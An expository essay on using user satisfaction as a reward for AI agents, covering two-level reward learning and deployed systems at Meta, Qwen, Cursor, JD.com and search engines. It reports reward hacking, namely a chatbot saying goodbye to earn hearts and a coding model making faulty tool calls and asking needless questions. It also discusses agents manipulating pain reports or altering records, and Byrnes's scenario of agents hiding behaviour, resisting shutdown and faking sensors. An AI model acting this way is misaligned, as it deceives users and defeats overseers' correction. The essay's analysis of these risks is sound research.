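The scheme is attractive because the agent gets far more sensor readings than ratings. A weekly rating gives 52 numbers a year, while a watch that records heart rate every minute gives 525,600, about 10,000 times as many. If the agent learned only from ratings, it would have to work out from 52 numbers which session suits a rainy Tuesday after a bad night. With two levels, it can learn much of this from the readings and needs the ratings only to set the weights.

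The ratio exaggerates the gain, since a heart rate at 10:01 is nearly the same as at 10:00. The readings also don't show whether the user would rather sleep longer or run further. That preference has to be learned from the 52 ratings, so the reward function can't have many parameters. Even if satisfaction were an exact weighted sum of 100 signals, 52 ratings would not be enough to determine the 100 weights. A neural network has far more parameters, so it would probably have to start from what a system had learned about other users.

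### A search over three weights

Suppose the reward is w × activity + (1 − w) × sleep, where activity and sleep are each scored from 0 to 10, and the outer process tries three values of w. The agent can choose among three plans. The first scores 2 for activity and 9 for sleep, the second 7 for both, and the third 9 for activity and 4 for sleep.

| Weight on activity | Plan the agent learns | Reward | User's average satisfaction |
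|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Early nights and one short walk | 7.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Regular walks and a fixed bedtime | 7 | 8 |
| 0.8 | Daily runs, some before dawn | 8 | 3 |

The outer process should choose a weight of 0.5. In all three rows, the agent correctly finds the plan with the highest reward for its weight. But the plan the user likes best earns the lowest reward in the table, and the plan they like least earns the highest. Rewards with different weights are on different scales, so the outer process can only compare the weights through the user's ratings.

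Real ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as a bad week at work. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the user tries each weight for one week, there is about a 14% chance that 0.2 will get a higher rating than 0.5. With four weeks each, the chance falls to about 2%, so the outer process can find the best of the three weights fairly reliably in 12 weeks. But if 0.6 would lead to an average satisfaction of 7.5, it differs from 0.5 by only half a point, a sixth of the 3-point difference between 0.5 and 0.2. Detecting that difference equally reliably takes 36 times as many ratings, or 144 weeks for each weight.

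Slow effects can make the search choose the wrong weight even without noise. The user might enjoy the daily runs at first and rate the first four weeks a 9, before the lack of sleep brings the rating down to 3. A search with four-week trials would choose 0.8. Trials of 12 weeks would include the drop, but three of them take 36 weeks. One trial can also affect the next, because a user worn out by the trial of 0.8 may give low ratings to the first weeks of the trial of 0.5. After each change of weight, the agent also needs time to learn a new plan, so the first ratings partly reflect the old one.

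Tastes also change. Suppose the user rates the 0.5 plan an 8 each week for half a year, then enters a race and rates the same plan a 4. Eight weeks later, the average of all 34 ratings is still about 7.1, so an outer process that relied on it would have little reason to change anything. The average of the last four ratings is 4, but its standard error is 1 point, compared with 0.34 for the long average, so it would also shift with a stressful month. The assistant would do better to ask, since the user can explain in one sentence that they have entered a race.

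### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Ratings are scarce, which is one reason not to use satisfaction directly as the reward. Another is that an agent may do better with a different reward even when it can observe its real goal at every step.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton call the learned reward an intrinsic reward and cite *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004). Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people or animals do it for its own sake. Chentanez and colleagues wanted artificial agents to build skills this way and later reuse them for many practical problems. The citation fits only loosely, because a reward based on heart rate and sleep is meant to serve one user's goal from the start.

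A closer ancestor is Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They separate the reward an agent learns from and the measure by which someone judges the agent, which they call fitness, by analogy with evolution. The optimal reward function is

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[fitness of an agent that learns from r]

where the average covers all the environments the agent might face. If one replaces fitness with user feedback, this is the outer level of Silver and Sutton's scheme. The best reward depends on the agent as well as the goal, so a faster learner might need a different one.

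In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry animal's reward by 0.04. Every function that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalised thirst.

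A likely explanation is that an animal rewarded only for food has to discover that walking to the water helps it get food many steps later, while a thirst penalty gives it an immediate reason to drink. With unlimited time, the learning algorithm would find the best policy from food alone, but the animal has only 75,000 steps, so the penalty helps. The penalty also has to be about the right size. Some reward functions kept the animal free of thirst for much longer, but it ate less.

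In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran an experiment in which the animal had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave the hungry animal more reward when it had just opened a box than at other times, so it learned where the boxes were and how to reach them before they held any food. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success. A fitness assistant might similarly reward regular bedtimes in the first month, although the user won't feel much better until the second.

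If the candidate reward functions include the goal itself, the best candidate will serve the goal at least as well as using the goal as the reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe choosing a reward this way as a means of compensating for an agent's limited computing resources. But the early experiments found the best reward by testing thousands of functions, each over whole simulated lifetimes. The fitness assistant can't run that search on a real user, who has only one lifetime.

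### The gradient through one policy update

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) gives human satisfaction as an example of a goal for which it is hard to write a reward function. The paper introduces a method that improves the reward while the agent is still learning, without restarting the learning for each candidate reward. After each change to the policy, the method calculates how a slightly different reward would have altered that change, and whether the altered policy would have come closer to the goal.

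In the simplest version, the policy learns only from the learned reward. The agent first updates its policy settings θ:

θ′ = θ + α G_η ∇θ log π_θ(a | s)

G_η is the return computed from the learned reward. The last term is the direction that makes action *a* more likely, and it equals ∇π/π in COACH.

Let J be the user feedback to expect under the new policy. The reward settings η affect J only by changing θ′, so the chain rule from calculus splits the effect into two factors:

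∇η J = ∇θ′ J × ∇η θ′

For the second factor, one differentiates the policy update. The old settings θ count as fixed, so η matters only through the return G_η. If the agent took action a at step t, this gives

∇η θ′ = α × [Σ γ^(i−t) ∇η r_η(i)] × ∇θ log π_θ(a | s)

where the sum covers all steps i from t onwards. A designer can compute this exactly, because it involves only the agent's own functions and what it has already done.

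The first factor requires feedback from the user. Ideally the agent would act under the new policy and collect new ratings. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the ratings from the old policy and correct for the difference in probabilities:

∇θ′ J ≈ G_user × ∇θ′ π_θ′(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)

G_user is the return counted in the user's feedback. The last step moves the reward settings a little in the direction that should increase J:

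η′ = η + β ∇η J

For example, suppose the assistant suggests either a walk or an early night. A single number θ determines the probability of a walk, 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. The learned reward is η for a walk, currently 0.8, and 0 for an early night. With α at 1 and averaging over both suggestions, the update is

θ′ = 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2

which raises the probability of a walk to 55%. The second factor is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, since raising η by 0.1 would have raised θ′ by 0.025. If the user rates walks 8 and early nights 6, the first factor is (8 − 6) × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.495. The product is about 0.12, so with β at 1 the reward for a walk rises from 0.8 to 0.92. If the user preferred early nights by the same margin, it would fall to 0.68.

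These figures assume that the assistant knows both average ratings. From a single week, it would estimate the first factor as 3.96 if it had suggested a walk and −2.97 if it had suggested an early night. The two estimates average 0.495, the correct value, but the average takes many weeks to settle. First subtracting a typical rating of 7 gives 0.495 in both cases. Zheng and colleagues use a learned value function for a similar purpose.

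The calculation covers only the next policy update. It may give little credit to a reward for early bedtimes if the benefit takes hundreds of updates to appear, so the method does not solve the problem of slow effects.

Zheng and colleagues tested a version in which the policy learns from the sum of the goal and the learned reward. It scored higher than the same agent without a learned reward in all 15 Atari video games they tried, by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because they tuned two of its settings and reported the best results, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. They also tested the method on five simulated robots that received the reward for their movements only every 20 steps. The learned reward clearly helped four and made the fifth worse.

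In a further test on the robots, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, as in Silver and Sutton's inner level. The results were similar to those with the sum for three of the five robots, worse for one and better for one. This is the best evidence here that an agent can pursue a goal it is never directly rewarded for. But each robot trained for a million steps, so the outer level received about 50,000 rewards, which a user giving one rating a week would need about 960 years to provide.

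### A recommender that revises its own reward

A video platform with billions of users has plenty of feedback. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that rewrites parts of its own recommendation model, including the reward. At the inner level, the model learns to rank videos to maximise a reward computed from people's behaviour during a session. At the outer level, language-model agents search for the reward, model structure and training method that do best on the company's long-term measures, within constraints such as training cost.

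The outer search has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part analyses user logs and proposes new reward functions as edits to the program code. It might find, for instance, that people spend longer on videos that get shared. The system then trains a model on each candidate and checks it against a fixed measure, such as how well its predictions match which videos people watched for a long time. It can't compare the models' training errors, for the same reason that rewards with different weights were not comparable in the fitness example. A model that only has to predict clicks has an easier task, and so a lower error, than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction. The slow part runs once a day, picks the most promising candidates for experiments on live traffic, and records the long-term results. Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

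Wang and colleagues report two changes to the reward, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Change | Effect on the measure for all of YouTube | Effect on the measure for one part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| A new signal for whether the user is actively engaged | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New values for four settings of the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

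The second change is especially relevant to Silver and Sutton's scheme because the system found it through live experiments alone, without the fast part. This took two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months and failed to find settings that improved both measures. Wang and colleagues also compared all the system's improvements, including those to the model's structure and training, with six months of launches by engineers. On average, the system's improvements beat 64% of those launches on the first measure and 73% on the second, even though their effects look tiny.

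This is good evidence that an automatic outer search can work in a real product, but weaker evidence about satisfaction. Wang and colleagues describe long-term user satisfaction as the goal, but they report results on business metrics that they don't name. Surveys are among the roughly one hundred signals and combinations they could use, along with watch time and how often people return. The company also tested its own system, and picking the winners from many experiments tends to make effects look larger than they are. A difference of 0.05% is detectable only because so many people use YouTube. With the fitness assistant, it would take at least two years to reliably detect a difference of half a point.

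Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, give the outer process even more freedom. A supervising agent reads the records of a language-model agent's training and changes the reward while training continues. Across tests with simulated users, the overall score was about 15% higher than with the strongest earlier method. The supervising agent could also rewrite the rules by which the simulated users responded. This makes sense when a simulated user gives away an answer it should have kept hidden, but with real users, the outer process must not be able to change the people whose satisfaction it is supposed to raise.

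### The case for gradual correction

Silver and Sutton argue that people can gradually correct a bad reward, just as they revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system or neglecting long-term well-being. In a podcast interview, Silver said that he did not claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

Gradual correction works well for mistakes that people notice and can undo. If the fitness assistant suggests too many long walks, a few weeks of low ratings will lead it to suggest something else, and the mistake does little harm in the meantime.

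Steven Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees that such correction works today. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that developers already train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if necessary, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction, because they can then hide their behaviour or make themselves hard to switch off. A lower rating the following Sunday also comes too late for actions that must not happen even once, such as an agent copying itself to other computers or rewriting its own reward.

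Having far more readings than ratings makes this worse. Between two weekly ratings, the agent can receive 10,080 readings and adjust its behaviour after each one. The less often people have to give feedback, the longer a bad reward can operate before anyone corrects it. A designer could let signs of distress interrupt the agent at once, or limit what it may do between ratings. Both precautions seem sensible, but neither follows from the two-level scheme.

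### When every available reward is dangerous

Byrnes's main objection to the two-level scheme applies however fast the outer process is. He imagines that the user has two buttons, one for good and one for bad, and that a small learning system uses them to set the weights on 100 signals, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He calls the set of available rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", because if every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

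The logic is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether every available reward is really that bad. For an assistant that can only suggest walks and bedtimes, clearly not every reward is, since a weight of 0.5 gave the user a plan they liked. Byrnes has in mind much more capable agents, which could raise the step count by coercing the user or by attaching the tracker to a machine that shakes it. If the reward is a weighted sum of readings, changing the weights does not remove this problem, because the agent can still increase its reward by faking any reading with a positive weight.

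The objection may not cover every reward a neural network could represent. The network that Silver and Sutton suggest takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, so it could in principle give a low reward whenever the agent tampers with a sensor. Byrnes replies that a learned reward will have loopholes too, and he invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so that he can point out its loopholes. He has not proved that all such functions fail, but Silver and Sutton, who are proposing to build the agent, have not described one that works.

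Even if the set contained a safe reward, the outer process might not find it, because it compares rewards by the feedback they have led to so far. Suppose one reward counts the steps the user takes and another counts the steps the tracker records. As long as the user wears the tracker, both lead to the same plans and the same ratings, so nothing in the data favours the first reward, which is the safe one. The two lead to different plans only once the agent discovers that it can move the tracker itself.

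### Two readings of a footnote

The footnote that cites Chentanez and colleagues also describes a second view of the scheme, in which human feedback can be seen as "a singular reward function forming the agent's overall objective", which the agent maximises by building and optimising an intrinsic reward. Byrnes doubts that this is exactly the same as the two-level scheme but does not explain the difference.

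The two readings differ in whether the agent itself pursues good ratings. On the two-level reading, the policy maximises r_η, and a separate process uses the ratings to adjust η. On the single-objective reading, the agent ultimately tries to maximise the ratings and uses the intrinsic reward as one of its tools. Both readings lead to the same policy if some available reward produces the policy with the best possible ratings and the outer process finds that reward. Otherwise the policies can differ.

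Suppose a cheerful message just before the Sunday question raises the rating by 1 point without changing the user's activity or sleep. If the inner reward depends only on activity and sleep, the message earns no reward, whatever the weights, so the agent has no reason to learn to send it. An agent that pursues the ratings directly would gain a point each week by sending it. The main version of Zheng and colleagues' method would learn to send the message, because its policy's reward includes the goal.

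Having two levels is not enough to prevent this, however. The example avoided the problem because its reward function did not take the agent's messages as input. If it did, the outer process might adjust η to reward cheerful messages because doing so leads to higher ratings. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward does depend on the agent's actions, and so would Silver and Sutton's network.

The designer faces a difficult choice about how many inputs the reward should have. With few inputs, the agent has less reason to influence the ratings, but the reward can't express much of what users want, and a capable agent could still fake the readings. With many inputs, the reward could express more and might even penalise tampering, but the outer process could also reward the agent for whatever makes people give good feedback, including pressuring them.

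## User satisfaction as a reward in deployed software

Several companies now train their software on users' reactions, and a chatbot with millions of users gets far more feedback than a fitness assistant with one. In most of these systems, engineers decide in advance which reactions count as satisfaction, and the software learns from them directly, with no outer process that searches for a better reward, as there is in YouTube's self-tuning recommender. The results therefore test Silver and Sutton's general claim that users' reactions can improve an agent, but not their two-level scheme.

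### Ratings, remarks and behaviour

A user can express satisfaction by rating an answer, by commenting on it in the conversation, or through behaviour such as accepting an edit, returning the next day or buying a product.

Ratings are the easiest signal of satisfaction to interpret, but few people give them. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Those users may differ from everyone else, and they usually react before trying the chatbot's advice.

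A remark such as "that's not what I asked for" is more informative because it shows what went wrong. But people complain much more often than they praise, so a satisfied user is hard to distinguish from an indifferent one, and some users give up without complaining.

Software can record every user's behaviour without any extra effort from them, but behaviour can have causes other than satisfaction. A programmer may accept a poor suggestion because fixing it is quicker than writing the code from scratch. Someone may return to a chatbot because yesterday's answer was wrong. A customer who chose and bought a product may no longer like it a month later.

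Interaction-grounded learning is designed to infer which reactions reveal satisfaction, but most products use a fixed rule. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple one for code suggestions. If the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, or edits something else, the software records a rejection. So a programmer who spends twelve seconds checking a long suggestion would count as having rejected it.

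### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used hearts as a reward for Meta's chatbot and tested the result on live users. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. A new user who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This correlation does not show that a chatbot that earns more hearts will keep more users, since people who like the chatbot will both give more hearts and return more often.

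Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's response, and whether the user gave it a heart. They included extra responses with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the data. They treated all other responses as negative examples, although most users who are happy with a response do not react to it.

The reward model was good at comparing versions of the chatbot. For ten versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts.

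The researchers then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. For all three, the reward put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as measured by separate reward models. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

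| | Weight 0 on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase is much less certain than the larger one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

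The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes just after the user had said hello. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn.

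This looks like a mistake in credit assignment. A user who puts a heart on the chatbot's goodbye may be thanking it for the whole conversation, but the reward model credits only the goodbye. Spreading the credit over earlier messages, as TAMER does with late feedback, might have reduced the problem.

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so their fall does not show that users found the answers less helpful. It is still a reason for caution, and the safety scores also fell. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, and removing some of these examples from the data made little difference. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This threshold would replace the weighted sum, so a cheerful goodbye could no longer make up for an unhelpful answer.

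### How a complaint changes a coding model

Developers can often learn what was wrong with an answer from a complaint, but not from a missing heart. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used conversations between the company's own senior engineers and a coding assistant. The team labelled the assistant's responses according to the engineers' reactions and trained a coding model directly on the labelled conversations. It decided against training a reward model on the conversations because a stronger coding model would learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

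The data contained 125,528 task records. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. An engineer who was happy with the result usually just moved on to the next request.

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to rename a function. The assistant renames it but also deletes a test, and the engineer replies, "No, put the test back." The complaint then becomes a training signal in four steps:

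1. Software removes the assistant's hidden reasoning, long outputs from its tools and other material that would distract from the conversation.
2. A second language model, Qwen-Plus, labels the reaction as negative and cites the engineer's words as evidence. It also records how confident it is, what kind of error occurred and whether the complaint was fair. If the reaction is ambiguous, it should choose neutral.
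3. The negative label applies to everything the assistant did in response to the request, including the renaming, which was correct.
4. Training makes this whole response less likely.

For the last step, the method, called Span-KTO, compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. It adds up the following difference over all the words and symbols in the response:

r = Σ (log probability under the current model − log probability under the frozen copy)

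It then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent responses, to get a = r − z. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the quantities that training tries to make as small as possible are

loss after a complaint = −λ σ(−βa)

loss after praise = −λ σ(βa)

The designer chooses β and λ, and λ can differ between complaints and praise. Suppose both are 1, the response has an r of 0.4, and z is 0.1. Then a is 0.3 and the loss after a complaint is about −0.43. If training lowers r to −0.5 and z stays the same, a is −0.6 and the loss falls to about −0.65, so the model learns to make the response less likely. The effect of a single complaint fades as the response becomes rare. Lowering a from −5 to −6, for example, reduces the loss by only 0.004.

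Responses with neutral labels serve as ordinary examples to imitate. This keeps most of the data useful, but the model also imitates responses that an engineer disliked without saying so.

The Qwen Team compared Span-KTO with two simpler methods that used the same conversations. One imitated all the responses equally. The other gave responses with praise a weight of 1.2 and those with complaints a weight of 0.8. On average over three public coding benchmarks, the first solved 41.8% of tasks and the second 44.4%. Leaving out the responses with complaints gave only 37.2%, probably because even a response that annoys the engineer contains a lot of correct work.

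Span-KTO did better than both. On Aone-bench, the company's private benchmark, it solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for equal imitation. The team highlights this gain of 13.3 percentage points. The gains were smaller on two public benchmarks that test repairs to real software, at 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows instructions, Span-KTO scored 67.4%, only slightly above the 67.0% for the simple weights.

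All three methods learned from the same conversations, so the results are good evidence that the labels help. But the Qwen Team ran the public benchmarks itself and compared the best saved version for each method, so these are not independent tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the private benchmark, and its tasks may resemble the work of the engineers who supplied the training data. If they do, other companies should expect a smaller gain. None of the benchmarks measures whether engineers were more satisfied.

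### Personal rewards from chat logs

The Qwen Team combined everyone's complaints, but one user may want short answers and another long ones. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to learn such differences from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In these conversations, 26.5% of user messages repeated or refined a request and contained some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

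A language model first summarised each user's earlier conversations in a short profile, for example that the user prefers figures and concrete evidence. The researchers tried two ways of using this profile. In the first, the model rewrote its answer in response to the user's complaint, and training made the rewritten answer more likely than the original, given the profile. In the second, which needs no complaint, the model wrote 64 answers to a request. A reward model given the profile scored them, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

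For evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model read the histories of 100 users and judged whether each user would prefer the tested model's answer or ChatGPT's original. In all four rows below, the tested model also had the user's profile.

| | Preferred overall | Better suited to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 31.3% | 39.8% |
| Trained with a reward model that ignores the profile | 48.4% | 54.2% |
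| Trained with a reward model that sees the profile | 52.5% | 62.3% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by complaints | 54.9% | 62.5% |

A generic reward model also produced most of the overall improvement. The user-specific methods added 4.1 and 6.5 points to the overall improvement, and about 8 points on how well the answer suited the user.

The complaints alone helped little. Training on every rewrite raised the score on the user-based evaluation by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 when the researchers first used reward models to remove poor examples. One reason may be that users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with Llama's because they did not want to train on ChatGPT's. If someone asked for sources because ChatGPT had given none, the Llama answer in the training data might already have included some.

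Ten people also compared the trained models with the original Llama model on 50 responses each, and preferred the trained ones 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This supports o3's verdict, but the participants were judging answers to other people's requests. No suitable public conversations existed for mathematics, so Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong without correcting it. Training on these exchanges raised average accuracy on four public reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Neither result shows that a live user would be more satisfied.

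### Code that programmers keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) describes a product that suggests code at the cursor. Its model learns from the code that programmers end up with, which avoids having to interpret complaints. The software records the text just before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer changes that text or moves to another file. It takes the code now between those two pieces of text as what the model should have suggested.

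For example, the model might suggest dividing a total by the number of items, and the programmer might add a check in case there are no items. The version with the check becomes the training example. A language model shortens it to a suitable length for one suggestion, and filters remove faulty code and private information. The model then learns by ordinary supervised learning, without a reward, so the system does not have to calculate how bad the first suggestion was.

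The researchers trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 50,000 such examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. External users accepted 25.0% of suggestions from the earlier model and 37.6% from the one trained with Echo.

These figures come from real use, but the acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions and programmers accept 26. If it made only the 50 safest suggestions and programmers accepted 18, the acceptance rate would rise to 36% even though the model helped less often. This may have happened with Echo, because some of its training examples teach it to suggest nothing. The share of all code that came from the model, which is a useful check, also rose, but by less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside it.

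Dong and colleagues do not describe randomly assigning users to the old and new models. They also improved several parts of the system during the five months, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. They acknowledge that programmers sometimes keep a quick fix because they have no time for a better one. The model would learn this fix as the correct answer.

### A new model every five hours

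Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, while people are using it. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and trains the next version on them. It can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor described this process in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The company argues that simulated users always differ somewhat from real ones, and that training on real interactions removes this source of error.

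According to a summary by daily.dev, Cursor reported that Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the company measured them itself. Faster responses may also have made users happier without any improvement in the code.

The same summary describes two kinds of reward hacking. Composer learned to make faulty tool requests, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of editing the code. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns +1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a turn without an edit earns 0. On a hard task where users would keep the model's edit only 30% of the time, editing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Asking a question or failing to make an edit earns 0, so the model learns to avoid hard tasks. A designer can penalise faulty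 tool requests fairly easily, but penalising questions is riskier because some of them prevent mistakes.

Frequent updates also favour quick reactions. If an edit causes a failure a week later, Cursor may have produced more than 30 newer versions by then. The failure could still be used for training, but the original reward would already have encouraged similar edits.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports independent tests of the later Composer 2.5 by Artificial Analysis. The model took an average of 6.7 minutes per task in Cursor's command-line program, compared with 8.8 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 at its medium reasoning setting in Anthropic's Claude Code. These tests measure the product's speed, but they cannot show how much users' reactions contributed to it, because Cursor trains its models in several ways.

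### Purchases and corrections in a shopping agent

A shopping agent can observe whether a conversation ends in a sale. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used records from an agent on the Chinese shopping site JD.com in two stages of training.

In the first stage, the agent saw a conversation that had led to a purchase and ranked the products that its search had found. Its reward depended on the position k of the product the customer had bought:

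reward = 1 / log₂(k + 1) if the product was in the top ten, and 0 otherwise

First place therefore earned 1, second place about 0.63 and third place 0.5. An answer in the wrong format earned −1.

The second stage used 8,249 examples, most of them for training, in which the customer's reaction suggested how the agent should have answered. In about two thirds of the examples, the customer added a requirement that the agent could have inferred from the context. Training worked much like the earlier method that used a complaint about whether water is wet, except that the model also received an explanation of what had gone wrong and recalculated the word probabilities for a newly written answer instead of the original one.

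The researchers tested the agent on records held out of training. It ranked the purchased product first in 26.8% of cases before training, 41.1% after the first stage and 42.1% after both. They also used a separate language model to judge whether the answers resolved the customer's problem. About 55% did before training, 56.8% after the first stage and 60.2% after both. Training only on corrections gave 60.1%, so the agent learned to rank products mainly from purchases and to respond to customers mainly from corrections.

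These tests use logged data, so they cannot show whether the new agent would sell more products or have more satisfied customers. The customers in the records had bought something after talking to an earlier agent. If the new agent recommends a product the customer would have liked even more, the test counts it as a mistake. The reward also does not depend on whether the customer later returned the product.

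One example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the judge can be too lenient. A customer wanted an outfit delivered that day. The earlier agent said its suggestions could arrive the same day, but its own list showed next-day delivery for each one. The customer didn't reply or buy anything, and the system treated this as a complete rejection, although the customer might have been interrupted. The trained agent again offered outfits from two of the same brands and said it had selected products to meet the deadline. The judge counted this as a solution. The example does not establish that the outfits could arrive that day, so the agent may only have become better at sounding helpful.

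### Estimating satisfaction with search summaries

Search engines increasingly place an AI-written summary above the list of results. People rarely rate these summaries, so a company might want to infer their satisfaction from what they do next. But the same behaviour can mean opposite things. Someone who clicks on a result and reads it for more than 30 seconds may have found the summary inadequate, or the summary may have made them curious about a related topic.

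*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents STaRS, a system that uses a language model to tell these cases apart. STaRS receives the search query, the summary, how long the user looked at different parts of the page, which results they opened and what they searched for next. It interprets each piece of behaviour in context and predicts the user's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

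The training data came from 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people who had answered a pop-up question about their satisfaction. The main part of the reward was

1 − |predicted score − user's score| / 4

so an exact prediction earned 1 and an error of two points earned 0.5. The model also earned reward for interpreting important pieces of behaviour in the same way as a stronger language model did.

On 1,318 searches reserved for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' own scores and were wrong by an average of 1.08 points. The best results from earlier methods were 0.41 and 1.23. In a smaller laboratory study with 31 participants, a version without this training had a correlation of 0.41. A correlation of 0.46 means that the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in users' scores. People who answer pop-up questions may also differ from those who close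 them.

The study compared satisfaction with several automatic measures of summary quality. On the larger dataset, measures of faithfulness to the sources correlated with satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.08. The measures may be poor, but users also cannot easily notice an unfaithful summary without checking the sources. A search engine that rewarded satisfaction alone might therefore do little to prevent false statements.

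Wang and colleagues do not use the predicted satisfaction as a reward, and leave that for future work. The predictions may already be good enough to compare two versions of a search engine over many searches. Training is a harder test, because the model that writes the summaries would learn to exploit any systematic errors in the predictions. Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with hearts when it compared versions of the chatbot, but training on it still taught the chatbot to say goodbye too early.

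## Agents that change the report instead of the outcome

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye early, which earned it more heart reactions without improving its answers. A fitness assistant could similarly learn to lower the pain scores people report without reducing their pain. This would be hard to detect from the scores alone, because the same improvement can have very different causes.

### Four ways a pain score can fall

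Suppose a user's weekly pain score falls from 7 to 4. There are four possible explanations:

1. The pain has eased.
2. The assistant has persuaded the user to give the same pain a lower score, for example by remarking that another 7 would be disappointing after so much progress.
3. The user's standards have changed, so that they now call a 4 what they used to call a 7.
4. The record is misleading, because the assistant has altered the stored score or chosen which answers to collect.

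*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduced a notation that helps separate these. In it, θ is a person's cognitive state, which includes their beliefs, emotions, preferences and anything else that affects how they judge events. In a simplified version, the report is R_θ(s), where s is what happened to the person. Treatment changes s, persuasion and new standards change θ, and altering the record changes neither.

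Asking the user to rate an earlier week again, the test for recalibration, also helps distinguish new standards from persuasion. A user who gave in to a remark about this week has no reason to change the earlier score. The distinction is not always clear, because a remark that the assistant repeats every Sunday may eventually become one of the user's standards.

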